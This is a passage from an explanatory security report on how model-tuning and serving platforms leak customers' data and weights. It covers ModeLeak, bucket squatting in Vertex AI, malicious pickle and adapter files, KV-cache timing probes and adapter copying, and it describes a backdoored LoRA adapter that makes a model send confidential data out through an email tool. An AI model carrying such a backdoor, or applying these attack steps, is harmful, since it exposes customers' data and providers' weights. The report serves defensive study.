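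To use that identity, the program contacts the metadata service, an internal address where each cloud machine can get information about itself. The reply includes a token, which works like a temporary password. When the program sends the token with a request to a storage system, the system treats the request as coming from the service identity. The program can also send the token to someone outside, who may be able to use it until it expires.

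If a job needs one folder of training data but its identity can read every folder in the company's account, even a flawless container would let the job copy them all, because each read is permitted. The container still matters, since an escape could expose other jobs on the same machine. But an attacker has to find a flaw to escape the container, whereas any code running in the job can use an overly broad identity.

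### ModeLeak

The most detailed example is *ModeLeak*, a November 2024 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes two attacks on Google's Vertex AI.

A project on Google's cloud is a group of resources with its own permissions. Vertex AI split the tuning and serving of a model across four projects. The customer's own project held the data and the registry of finished models. Google ran the tuning process, the customer's custom job and the deployed model in three separate tenant projects, which are projects that Google owns and uses to run the service on the customer's behalf.

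The first attack needed only permission to create custom jobs. Unit 42 submitted a container with a back door, and Vertex AI ran it under an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. This identity could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The job's permissions weren't limited to those of the user who submitted it, so a junior employee, or a thief with that employee's password, could have used a training job to get at data the employee wasn't allowed to see. Running the job in a separate project didn't prevent this, because Google had given the job's identity wide access to the customer's project.

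The same job also exposed some of Google's internal software. A setup script on the machine contained the locations of Google's internal software repositories. Unit 42 used these to download container images (the files from which containers start) that its original account had no permission to open. Unit 42 couldn't establish how far this access went.

For the second attack, Unit 42 exported an ordinary model from Vertex AI. The exported folder included a settings file that named the container to run. The researchers substituted their own container, imported the altered model and deployed it, which opened a back door in the serving project. A real attacker could post such a model online and wait for a company to import and deploy it, which would run the attacker's container.

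The deployed model ran under a different identity, which could read but not change anything; Unit 42's attempts to create, delete and update resources all failed. But the identity could obtain credentials for the project's three Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers under common management) because Google had linked its cloud identities to the clusters' own accounts. From inside the clusters, the researchers could see models that other teams at their company had deployed, and they used the identity's token to download the containers.

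In the last step, the same identity could list and copy the storage buckets where Vertex AI kept every model deployed from the customer's project, including the adapter files of fine-tuned language models. This step needed no access to the clusters. Google had greyed out the export button for the fine-tuned models in its console, but the identity that served them could still read their files.

Unit 42 did all this in its own test environment, and the adapters came from its own project. It didn't report reaching another customer's models or the base weights of any Google model. Google stored the tuned models as adapters, which probably limited the possible loss. If the buckets had held merged checkpoints, the same read-only identity could have copied complete models.

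Google fixed both flaws, according to Unit 42, but the broad identity from the first attack, the Custom Code Service Agent, was still in use more than a year later. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that Vertex AI attached it by default to clusters running Ray, a tool for spreading work over many machines. A user with a role meant only for viewing could click a link in the console, gain full control of the cluster's main machine and take the agent's token. The token gave read and write access to the project's storage and BigQuery data, but not the ability to manage other identities. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team.

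### Pickle in the Middle

In ModeLeak, the attacker needed an account in the victim's project or a victim who deployed a poisoned model. In 2026, Hadad, also of Unit 42, found an attack that needed neither. An attacker with an unrelated Google Cloud account could replace the victim's own model during an upload.

The flaw was in the Python software that customers use to send models to Vertex AI. The software uploads the model's files to a storage bucket, and Google's service collects them from there. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the software built a name from the customer's project identifier and region, such as my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1. Bucket names are unique across all of Google's customers, so an attacker who knew the identifier could create that bucket first. The software checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it.

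The attacker also had to set the bucket's permissions so that the victim could upload to it and Google could read from it. When a model arrived, a small program in the attacker's account downloaded the original and replaced it with a malicious pickle file. In Hadad's test, the program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and finished the replacement after 1.4 seconds, before Google's service read the file at 2.5 seconds.

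The victim saw nothing unusual. When the victim deployed the model, the serving software opened the pickle file. This ran the attacker's code, which sent the serving identity's token to the attacker. With the token, the attacker could read model files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. The attacker could also list the names of the victim's BigQuery datasets and tables, and read Google's logs about the project.

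The missing ownership check let one customer interfere with another's upload and copy the uploaded model before any malicious code ran. The serving identity then gave the attacker access to the victim's other models. This identity had the same name as the one in ModeLeak and could again read files from other deployments, so whatever Google changed in 2024 had not limited it to a single model.

The attack worked only if the victim had never used the default bucket in that region and hadn't specified a different one. Hadad lists versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 as affected. Google's first fix, in version 1.144.0 on 31 March 2026, added a random string to the bucket's name to make it unpredictable. Version 1.148.0, on 15 April, added the ownership check. Customers have to install the new version themselves because the software runs on their side.

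Hadad used a language model to search the code for places where a customer's details determined the name of a cloud resource. Attackers can use the same method, which Hadad says greatly speeds up work that once took days.

### Hugging Face, SAP and Replicate

Researchers at Wiz found comparable problems at three other companies in 2024. Wiz uploaded a copy of the language model GPT-2 to Hugging Face as a pickle file that opened a back door when loaded. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but it would run even labelled files because many users still depended on the format.

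The malicious model ran in a container on Amazon's cloud. From there, Wiz requested the whole machine's identity from the metadata service and used it to obtain secrets from the Kubernetes cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. The decisive step was an ordinary request for an identity that the container should not have been able to get, though Wiz describes its method as a container escape.

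The attack on SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, depended more on the network. Wiz began with a normal training job. SAP restricted the job's network traffic with a proxy, a program that filters connections, but exempted the proxy's own traffic. SAP also let customers choose the user ID their job ran under. When Wiz chose the proxy's user ID, the restrictions no longer applied to its job.

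Wiz found that an administration server on SAP's internal network required no password, and used it to take control of the cluster. An attacker could have done the same and read customers' models, datasets and code, and the keys to their accounts on other clouds. SAP fixed the first flaw in February 2024, but Wiz got around the fix within two weeks, and SAP didn't finish the repairs until May.

Replicate, which hosts models that customers package as containers, had avoided the identity problem. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers' container had no Kubernetes identity and that they couldn't easily escape from it. However, the container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that was already logged in to a queue of customers' requests. The traffic was unencrypted, so Wiz could insert its own commands.

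Wiz targeted a request from its own second account to avoid touching anyone else's data. It intercepted the prompt and the answer, which it showed it could change. An attacker could have done the same to other customers and perhaps queried their private models, though Wiz didn't report access to the model files. Replicate fixed the flaw promptly. A narrow identity therefore isn't enough if customers' containers share a network with the provider's internal systems.

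### Customers' models and the provider's base weights

In these cases, outsiders found ways to reach customers' models on shared platforms, but no customer reached the base weights of a closed model.

In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026), researchers used the default identity of an AI agent deployed on Vertex AI to download private container images that form the core of Google's agent service. The identity could also read every storage bucket in the customer's project. The images could help an attacker look for more flaws, but Unit 42 reported no model weights in them. The researchers also found the name of a restricted Google bucket, but the identity lacked permission to open the bucket. Google told them that the identity couldn't alter its production images either.

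One reason for the difference is that platforms seldom let customers' code run beside closed weights, though Amazon's customer-managed clusters for Nova are a partial exception. Researchers have therefore had many more chances to attack customers' models than base weights.

Ethical limits on security research may also partly explain why the published cases involve customers' models rather than closed base weights. Wiz could test Replicate's queue on its own second account, but researchers outside Google have no Gemini model of their own to use as a test target. A researcher who found a route to closed weights might stop before copying anything, and the provider might prefer to keep the details private. The published cases are therefore only weak evidence that base weights are safe, though they are good evidence about the risk to customers' models.

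### Limiting what a job can reach

Three measures would have limited most of these attacks, but each leaves a gap.

| Measure | Where it would have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that can read only one job's files | ModeLeak, Hugging Face and the later stages of Pickle in the Middle | Shared network connections, as on Replicate |
| Separate projects and networks for each customer | SAP and Replicate | Leaks between one customer's own models, as in ModeLeak |
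| File formats that can't contain code | Hugging Face and Pickle in the Middle | Containers and custom Python files |

Google already lets customers run jobs under accounts with narrower permissions, but customers have to set them up. According to Google Cloud, a custom training job runs under the Custom Code Service Agent unless the customer attaches another account. By attaching a different account for each person, a company could let many employees start jobs in one project while limiting each person's jobs to one storage bucket. In *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, Google Cloud recommends that customers choose permissions individually because its ready-made roles "often contain more permissions than you need".

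Google Cloud allows only 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, so a company with 50 teams would need at least three projects to give each team its own identity in one region. Batch inference, which answers many stored prompts in one job, still uses the default identity to reach storage and BigQuery. For deployed models, Google advises customers to rely on the default identity only for reading the model's own files, but Hadad's test shows that it could do more. Customers can't narrow the default identity's permissions, but they can replace it with a custom account.

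These settings protect the customer's data but do little to protect the provider's base weights, because a malicious customer would choose the broadest identity available. The provider has to restrict the available identities itself. It could split a job between two identities. Its own program would load the base weights under one, and the customer's code would run under the other, which could read only the customer's dataset. The two programs would need separate machines or very strong isolation, because otherwise the customer's code might read the weights from memory or obtain the token for the provider's identity.

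A provider can also stop containers from obtaining the identity of the machine they run on. Wiz recommends an Amazon setting that limits how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can travel. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the machine but not its containers.

Keeping each customer in a separate project can limit the damage when another protection fails. In Pickle in the Middle, the attacker crossed from one customer to another during the upload, but the stolen token worked in the victim's tenant project and didn't open other customers' models in Hadad's test. SAP kept many customers' jobs in one cluster, so control of that cluster exposed all of them. Customers can make similar divisions themselves, and Unit 42 advises companies to test unfamiliar models outside the environment that holds their production models.

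A safe file format such as safetensors removes the risk of opening a model file, because the file holds only numbers and a description of them, and reading it correctly never requires running code from it. That protection disappears if the same upload includes Python files. Li and colleagues show that malicious model code can make a model memorise secrets from its training data, which the attacker later retrieves through ordinary questions. Cutting off the job's network access therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

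A stricter platform would accept only model weights and supply all the code. Customers could then use only model designs the provider supports, so the platform would not suit anyone working on a new architecture. The rule is much less restrictive for adapters, because the provider already has the base model's code and the customer supplies only the extra matrices.

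## Many customers' adapters on one shared model

A platform that accepts only adapters still has to load each customer's file into the program that runs the base model. Serving software usually attaches many adapters to one copy of the base weights, because a separate merged model for each customer would need far more memory. Sharing the base weights leaves fewer complete models for a thief to find, but it puts unrelated customers' adapters in the same program.

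### How one copy serves many customers

A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token. If it handles several requests as a batch, it can use one reading for all of them. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that increasing the batch from one request to 32 lengthened each step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds when the texts were short.

Ordinary batching works only if all the requests are for the same model. Punica and a similar system from the same year, S-LoRA, removed that limit for LoRA models, which share most of their arithmetic. If request i comes from customer c, each adapted matrix gives

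yᵢ = Wxᵢ + B_c(A_c xᵢ)

Suppose a batch contains two requests from customer 1, one from customer 2 and one for the untuned model. The chip multiplies all four inputs by W in a single operation. It then adds customer 1's correction to the first two results and customer 2's correction to the third, and leaves the fourth unchanged. The corrections add little work because A and B are much smaller than W.

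The chip doesn't have to hold every adapter. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copied to the chip only those the current batch needed. While one batch ran, the server checked the queue and fetched adapters for the next. Copying a whole adapter takes about 2 milliseconds, according to Chen and colleagues, compared with about 30 for each generation step, so a new request can join the batch almost immediately.

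Providers don't merge every adapter because each merged copy is as large as the full model. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at 16 bits, while a rank-16 adapter takes up about 55 MB, assuming the same ratio as in the earlier examples.

| 100 customers | Separate merged models | One base with 100 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 1,400 GB | 19.5 GB |
| 80 GB chips needed for the weights alone | 18 | 1 |
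| Complete models | 100 | 1 |

A busy service would run several replicas of the base model, each a complete copy. But the number of replicas depends on traffic, whereas merging creates at least one complete model per customer, even for customers who send one request a week.

In 2023 tests on one 80 GB chip, Sheng and colleagues served 2,000 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model at 7.6 requests a second, only slightly slower than the 8.1 they reached with five adapters. Five merged copies on the same chip handled only 2.0 requests a second, and 100 copies didn't fit. Also in 2023, Chen and colleagues reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems, while adding 2 milliseconds per token. Merging was still faster for a single adapter in Sheng and colleagues' tests, so it can make sense for a customer who rents dedicated machines.

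Shared serving is now standard enough that researchers are working on its remaining bottlenecks. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes systems that host tens to hundreds of adapters at once, limited by the chip's memory and the time spent copying adapters to it. Its method shrinks each customer's part to rank 1 or 2 by adding it to a larger shared adapter that the provider trains on public data. The paper warns that compressing many customers' finished adapters together instead may weaken the separation between customers, because the shared part comes from private adapters.

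### Provider-trained and uploaded adapters

When a provider trains an adapter, the provider's software writes the file. The customer's data affects the numbers in the file, but the provider controls its format, labels and dimensions. Managed fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI and Microsoft work this way.

A customer who uploads an adapter chooses every byte of the file. The provider must then read the file and load its contents into the memory of the process that holds the base weights. Today this mostly happens with open-weight models, but it would matter more if the provider of a closed model accepted uploaded adapter backups.

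### From an uploaded file to the chip's memory

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, show what happens to an adapter file and what can go wrong.

The server first has to fetch the adapter file. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, an operator can list adapters when the server starts, or a client can ask the running server to load one by sending a name and a path. If a request names an unknown model, an optional plugin searches a folder, a storage bucket or Hugging Face for an adapter with that name, and vLLM loads the first one found. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar loading request in its serving software, Dynamo, which uses the server's own credentials to open cloud storage.

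If customers could send these requests directly, one of them could give the address of another customer's adapter, and the server would fetch it because the server has permission. Two customers who chose the same name for their adapters might also get the wrong file. A checked file can also change before the server loads it. Operators can guard against this by pinning a model to a fixed version, but Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* describes a flaw that let vLLM load some of a pinned model's files from a different version.

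Next, the server parses the file, turning its bytes into matrices. vLLM versions before 0.7.0 would run code hidden in a PyTorch model file, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) explains. The developers tried to fix this by setting PyTorch to accept only weights, but that setting didn't work properly before PyTorch 2.6.0. GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025) lists vLLM 0.8.0 as the first version with a complete fix. Later versions of vLLM, from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0, could run Python code from a model's repository even if the operator had not allowed remote code, according to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker.

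Both flaws concern whole models, and neither advisory mentions the adapter loader. They are still relevant because the attacker's code would run on the machine that holds the base weights. Safetensors files keep out hidden code, but data containing only numbers can also be used to attack a server. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) describes a flaw, present from vLLM 0.10.2, in how the server read prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a client can send in place of text. Malformed lists could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and possibly run code.

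The server should then check that the matrices fit the base model and that their rank is within the configured limit. But some models made up of many expert layers have two possible adapter layouts, and when vLLM supports both at once, it does not check that the caller has declared the right one. If the caller declares the wrong one, the adapter loads without an error, but its weights go in the wrong place and the model produces nonsense.

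Vulners' *CVE-2026-10300* records a flaw in the adapter manager of SGLang 0.5.10.post1, where a manipulated adapter path triggers an assertion, a check that halts the code when something unexpected happens. If that brought down the whole server, every customer on it would lose service. This is the only one of these flaws in the adapter code itself.

Finally, the server copies the matrices into the chip's memory. In Sheng and colleagues' design, adapters share one pool of memory with the intermediate results of customers' requests, and specialised code uses an index to find the right pieces. If the index is wrong, the server could apply another customer's adapter or read another customer's data. Nobody appears to have published an attack that does this.

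An adapter can pass every check and still be malicious. In *LoRA backdoor threat* (September 2026), Mike Hepburn of Red Hat reproduced an attack with a 35 MB adapter for a small Qwen model. The adapted model answered ordinary questions normally, but when given confidential drug data, it called a harmless stand-in for an email tool to send the data to an outside address. Such an adapter endangers the people who use it, but it doesn't affect requests that use other adapters, and it can't read the base weights.

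### vLLM's warnings

vLLM's developers tell operators not to load adapters at runtime in production except in "an isolated, fully trusted environment". The feature is off by default. vLLM's *Security* calls it "not a secure operation" and advises operators to let only trusted administrators use it, with a proxy or network controls to keep everyone else out.

A loading request can replace an existing adapter while keeping its name, which is one reason for caution. A customer who could send that request might replace someone else's adapter, and the victim's application would keep using the same name. Hepburn also notes that an attacker can load an adapter, use it and unload it in three requests, leaving little trace beyond ordinary web logs.

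An access key alone is weak protection. vLLM can require a key for loading adapters, but a flaw present from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 let callers bypass it, according to another entry in the Nixpkgs Security Tracker. Some of vLLM's other control functions never require the key, including one that updates the base model's weights. An outsider who reached that function might change the model for every customer.

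A provider can still offer uploads if customers have no direct access to the serving program. The provider's upload service would receive the file, check it and choose where to store it, and only that service could make the server load it. Because vLLM selects adapters by name, a gateway would also have to check that the customer sending a request is allowed to use the adapter named in it.

### When a cache uses the wrong adapter

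As a model processes a prompt, it calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in each attention layer. The model needs them again to process later tokens, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. With prefix caching, the server also reuses them for any later request that begins with the same text, so it doesn't have to process that text again.

Adapters often change the matrices that produce the keys and values, so the same text can have different cache entries under different adapters. The server needs to label each entry with the adapter as well as the text. vLLM does this by default (*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, 2025), and NVIDIA's Dynamo includes the adapter's name in its label.

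*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) reports a test of SGLang with a shared cache store whose labels didn't identify the adapter. Two adapters with random weights used each other's cache entries, and the model's output changed on all six test prompts. With the store switched off, the adapters stayed separate.

SGLang 0.5.20 added an adapter identifier to the label, which only partly solved the problem. If an operator replaces an adapter's weights but keeps its name and path, the label can stay the same. In the researchers' test, the new adapter received the old one's cached results for an entire 5,376-token prefix.

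This kind of error damages answers more than it exposes secrets. An entry matches only if both requests begin with the same text, so the recipient already knows that text. But the answer partly reflects the other adapter, so it could reveal a little about how that adapter behaves.

Some designs deliberately share cache entries between adapters. Activated LoRA, for example, takes effect only partway through a prompt, so everything before that point has the same cache entries as the base model. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests sharing with ordinary adapters, where the entries don't match exactly. It measures speed and quality but not leakage between customers.

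### What response times reveal

Even a correctly labelled cache can leak information, because answers arrive faster when the opening text of a request is already cached. Addagada (2026) measured this in *Governing the KV Cache*, using vLLM 0.26.0 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first word of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive if the text was new and 32.8 milliseconds if it was cached. An attacker can therefore send a guess, time the reply and learn whether another customer recently sent the same text.

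Guessing free text is impractical on current versions of vLLM, which cache text in blocks of 16 tokens by default. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But many business applications use a fixed template, such as a request for the transactions on an account, identified by its number. If the attacker knows everything except an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and checking whether a particular account is in the cache takes a single request.

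*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference the attack relies on was clearest with large models, long shared openings and lightly loaded servers. Under heavy load, waiting times hid it almost completely.

In 2024, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* reported that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI shared caches in ways that made such attacks possible. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Azure OpenAI by subscription and Amazon Bedrock by account. vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default, but since the flaw was disclosed as CVE-2025-46570, operators have been able to add a secret value, or salt, to the label so that only requests with the same salt can share entries.

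Neither Addagada nor Pennas and colleagues used adapters. On a server that labels cache entries by adapter, two customers with different adapters shouldn't be able to probe each other's prompts, because their entries never match. The risk remains for customers who use the untuned model and for people who share an adapter, such as the patients of a hospital that runs one tuned chatbot. Sharing entries between adapters, as Activated LoRA does, would bring the risk back for everyone unless the operator also used salts.

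### Copying an adapter through its answers

An attacker can also try to copy an adapter by sending it queries. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) did this in *StolenLoRA* to image classifiers tuned with LoRA, for instance to recognise bird species. The attacker knows only the names of the categories. A language model writes varied descriptions of each category, an image generator turns them into pictures, and the attacker trains a new adapter on these pictures and the victim classifier's answers for the most uncertain ones.

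The main version of the attack, using 10,000 questions and the same base model as the victim, produced copies that were 83% to 97% as accurate as the originals on five datasets. The range was 49% to 76% when the base models differed. The abstract links the top figure of 96.6% to attacks across different base models, but the detailed results show that figure only for the same base model.

The result could also apply to closed language models, even though outsiders don't have the base weights. Another customer of the same fine-tuning service could train on the same base by collecting answers from a victim's tuned model and uploading them as training data. The attacker would need access to the victim's model, perhaps through a public chatbot. Nobody has shown that the attack works as well on language models, whose answers vary much more than a choice among bird species.

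Wang and colleagues tested a defence that uses two adapters, trained to be accurate but to differ as much as possible in their predictions, and picks one at random to answer each query. On the bird dataset, it lowered the copy's accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the copy used the same base model and 14 when it used a different one. The customer would have to train and store two adapters for this modest protection.

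Only one of these leakage experiments involved several adapters on a language-model server.

| Experiment | What it ran on | Several adapters on one server? |
|---|---|---|
| *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* | SGLang with a shared cache store | Yes |
| Addagada's timing measurements | vLLM with one model | No |
| Pennas and colleagues' timing attacks | vLLM, one model at a time | No |
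| Wang and colleagues' copying attack | Tuned image classifiers | No |

Sheng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did run many adapters together, but they measured performance, not security.

### Fewer complete copies, more customers around each

Sharing a base model helps protect the provider from thieves who aren't customers, because fewer files and machines hold a complete model. It helps less against a malicious customer. Suppose one of the 100 customers in the earlier example uploads a file that takes over the program reading it. With separate merged models, the attacker gets one merged model, which is worth nearly as much as the base. With a shared server, the attacker gets the base weights and perhaps the other 99 customers' adapters and prompts. The provider loses about as much either way, but the customers lose much more when they share a server.

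If the provider trains every adapter itself, this route mostly disappears, and sharing one model is clearly better for protecting the base weights. Letting customers upload adapters for a closed model is harder to justify on a shared server.

### What isolation costs

Running a separate process for each customer is the strongest ordinary option and the most expensive. In Sheng and colleagues' 2023 test, dividing one chip among five merged models cut throughput by about three quarters compared with sharing the base. Newer software might narrow the gap, but each process would still need its own copy of the weights. A provider could instead keep uploaded adapters on one group of servers and provider-trained adapters on another. In the 100-customer example, this would take only one extra copy of the base model, though customers who upload adapters would still share a copy with one another.

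Red Hat recommends loading only approved adapters when the server starts and identifying each by a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do. This suits a company with a few adapters but not a service where customers upload new ones every hour. Such a service could have a separate program, with no access to the base weights, read each upload, check the dimensions and write the numbers to a new file. There seems to be no published measurement of the overhead, but the program would run once per upload rather than once per request.

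Separating the caches slows responses more when customers' prompts have a lot in common. Pennas and colleagues compared complete separation with their own system, which stops sharing a piece of text only after different users have reused it. Their system achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency, but it left about 4% of prompts with sensitive details unprotected. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where customers' prompts begin to differ, and estimates by calculation that this would keep 93% of the time saved by caching. He tested his main defence only in simulation. *Mirage* (2026) disguises response times only when somebody seems to be probing the cache.

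Complete separation should have almost no downside for customers who each have their own adapter, because their cache entries already differ. A provider has little reason not to give each customer a secret salt as well, in case the adapter label fails as it did in SGLang.

Specialised hardware can hide an adapter even from the provider, but *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) puts only one base model and one adapter on each protected machine. The paper notes that batching several customers' adapters would require separate keys and caches for each.

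## Closed models fine-tuned on another company's cloud

A cloud company sometimes fine-tunes a closed model that another company developed. An organisation has custody of a model's weights if its staff run the systems that hold them, whoever owns the model. For example, OpenAI owns GPT-4.1, but Microsoft has custody of the copy that Azure customers tune. OpenAI also has its own copy, so a thief can attack either company.

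### One company or two

OpenAI's models on Azure and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock are hosted on clouds run by other companies. Amazon and Google fine-tune Nova and Gemini on their own clouds, so neither needs to share its weights with another company for tuning. Claude tuning on Bedrock began in 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. The service was still running in May 2026, according to Sawers, but it isn't clear whether it continues.

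Microsoft's part of this business is shrinking. GPT-5 is the only closed OpenAI model left for new customers to tune, and Microsoft admits them only by invitation. Amazon has been adding options for its own models. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) introduced ready-made training recipes for three Nova models, including recipes that train the whole model. On its product page *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* (December 2026), Amazon also invites SageMaker customers to write their own training loops, but doesn't specify whether they can do this with Nova. If they can, RAND's warning about customers who choose their own loss functions could apply to a closed model.

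### Where the weights, data and keys are

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models inside Azure and says they don't interact with any service that OpenAI runs. It stores a customer's training file with the customer's Azure resource and doesn't make the file available to OpenAI. The tuned model is for that customer's exclusive use, and the customer decides who may use it and when to delete it. Microsoft runs the storage, although it describes the storage as part of the customer's own Azure directory.

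Microsoft always encrypts stored data with its own keys, and customers can add their own. Microsoft says that a customer who adds a key must give the Azure resource's machine account permission to unwrap it. Microsoft's systems can then decrypt the model until the customer withdraws that permission.

On Bedrock, AWS runs a separate account for each developer whose models it offers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers can't enter these accounts. Accounts are the main boundary for permissions on AWS, so a mistake in the account for Anthropic's models shouldn't expose another developer's models. AWS doesn't say whether fine-tuning happens in the same accounts as ordinary inference.

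AWS also stores and manages the tuned models. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* says Bedrock doesn't keep the training data after the job or share it with third parties, which would include Anthropic. By default, AWS encrypts tuned models with keys that customers can't see or audit. If a customer supplies a key, Bedrock also uses it to control access to the model, by storing a small piece of encrypted data beside the model and checking that the person's role can decrypt it. An intruder who stole permission to use Bedrock, but not the key, therefore shouldn't be able to query the tuned model.

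| | OpenAI models on Azure | Claude on Bedrock | Nova on SageMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the base weights | Microsoft | AWS | AWS |
| Training data | Azure storage tied to the customer's resource | AWS keeps none after the job | The customer's own storage bucket |
| Tuned weights | Azure storage tied to the customer's resource | Storage that AWS manages | A bucket that AWS owns |
| Keys for the tuned weights | Microsoft's, plus the customer's if it wants | AWS's or the customer's | AWS's, or the customer's on some routes |
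| Can the developer see the training data? | Microsoft says no | AWS says no | Amazon is both developer and operator |

Google's arrangement resembled Nova's when Unit 42 examined it in 2024, with training data in the customer's project and tuned adapters in Google's.

These promises mostly concern customers' data. Neither Microsoft nor AWS appears to have published who holds the encryption keys for another developer's base weights.

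### What Amazon forbids on SageMaker

Customers who tune Nova on SageMaker have more control over the infrastructure than customers of most closed models. They choose the machines and a recipe, which is a settings file that tells AWS's software how to train the model. Full fine-tuning of Nova 2 Lite takes at least four machines with 32 GPUs in total, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*. While the job runs, those machines hold the whole model and its training state.

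A customer training an open-weight model on SageMaker can run almost any program on the machines. AWS removes several ordinary features when the customer trains Nova instead. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* lists them and attributes two of the restrictions to "security controls".

Customers can't log in to the main training machine with SSH, the standard tool for running commands on a remote computer. AWS mentions this as a limitation for people who want to check memory use, but it also directly protects the base weights. Someone with SSH access could search the disk for weights, try to read them from the training program's memory, or request the job's token from the metadata service. Some attacks remain possible because AWS's software still has to read the customer's recipe and data, and a flaw in that software might give an attacker the same control.

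The other restriction is that Nova jobs can't use warm pools, a SageMaker feature that keeps a machine running after a job ends so that the customer's next job starts sooner. AWS doesn't explain why, but the next job might run the customer's own container on a machine whose disk or chips still held parts of Nova. A flaw like LeftoverLocals could then expose those remnants. Without warm pools, customers wait longer for each job to start, but AWS can wipe the machines before anyone uses them again.

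AWS also keeps Nova checkpoints in buckets that it owns, which protects them after the job has finished because even the administrator of a customer's AWS account doesn't administer the account that holds the weights. If a customer supplies an encryption key for a SageMaker training job, AWS requires the identity that submits the job, rather than the job's own role, to have permission to use the key. An intruder who took over the running job might then be unable to use the key for anything else. Under AWS's HyperPod instructions, customers still can't use their own keys for these buckets.

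AWS also limits customers of SageMaker training jobs to viewing metrics in TensorBoard, a tool for plotting training progress. The job therefore doesn't need a connection to an outside monitoring service, which an intruder might use to send out weights. AWS gives no security reason for this limit, and security may not have been the motive, since AWS documents a second monitoring tool, MLflow, for HyperPod.

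### Customers' roles and Amazon's weights

Several parts of the Nova service access Amazon's buckets through roles in the customer's account, which are AWS's usual form of service identity. For example, customers who import a tuned Nova model into Bedrock must give their Bedrock role access to the Amazon-managed bucket, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*. AWS also says that customers who use Nova Forge on HyperPod must give their cluster's role access to the buckets containing Nova's checkpoints and Amazon's training data.

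An administrator can usually take on any role in the company's account and use its permissions from a laptop. This doesn't necessarily let the administrator download Nova, because reading another account's bucket requires permission from both accounts. AWS owns the bucket, so it can reject requests that don't come through Bedrock or from an approved group of machines. It presumably does something like this, but its instructions to customers don't describe the rule. If the rule is too loose, a customer might be able to copy the weights without finding a software flaw.

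AWS has introduced a safer design, the restricted model package, which gives the customer an identifier for the tuned model instead of its storage address. According to AWS's *Restricted Model Packages*, customers can decide who may use the model but can't view, download or export the weights. Only trusted parts of SageMaker can create these packages.

AWS's published code for deploying models on Bedrock, *Source code for sagemaker.serve.bedrock_model_builder*, looks up the checkpoint's address for an ordinary Nova training job and passes it to Bedrock. For a restricted package, it passes only the package's identifier, and Amazon's systems find the weights. The customer's role then probably doesn't need permission to read the bucket, so a mistake in the bucket's rules would be less dangerous.

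So far, AWS has used restricted packages only for multi-turn reinforcement learning, which trains a model on multi-step tasks. It planned to let customers start further training from these packages by the third quarter of 2026. Fully fine-tuned Nova models, which would benefit most from the design, still have a storage address that customers pass between services.

### Serving complete Nova models

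When AWS brought Nova fine-tuning to SageMaker in 2025, customers ran the tuned models on Bedrock. Customers who had trained an adapter could pay by use, but those who had fine-tuned the full model had to reserve capacity.

In February 2026, AWS began letting customers run custom Nova models on machine types they choose. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* says customers had asked for the control they already had with open-weight models. The service accepts only fully fine-tuned or merged models, and AWS's *SageMaker Inference* directs customers with unmerged adapters to Bedrock. A LoRA customer who wants to choose the hardware must therefore use a merged checkpoint. When the service adds machines to handle more traffic, each new set of machines running the model needs its own complete copy.

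According to AWS's *Getting Started*, the customer deploys a tuned model by specifying a container image supplied by AWS, the address of the tuned weights and a role from the customer's own account. SageMaker then takes 15 to 30 minutes to start the machines, copy the weights to them and launch the container, after which the customer can send prompts.

The guide doesn't mention any way for customers to log in to the serving machine or download the weights, but it doesn't explicitly rule out either. AWS explains elsewhere that Nova checkpoints stay in its own buckets. The guide's sample address points to a bucket called "your-bucket-name", but this is only a placeholder and doesn't establish that the customer owns the weights' storage.

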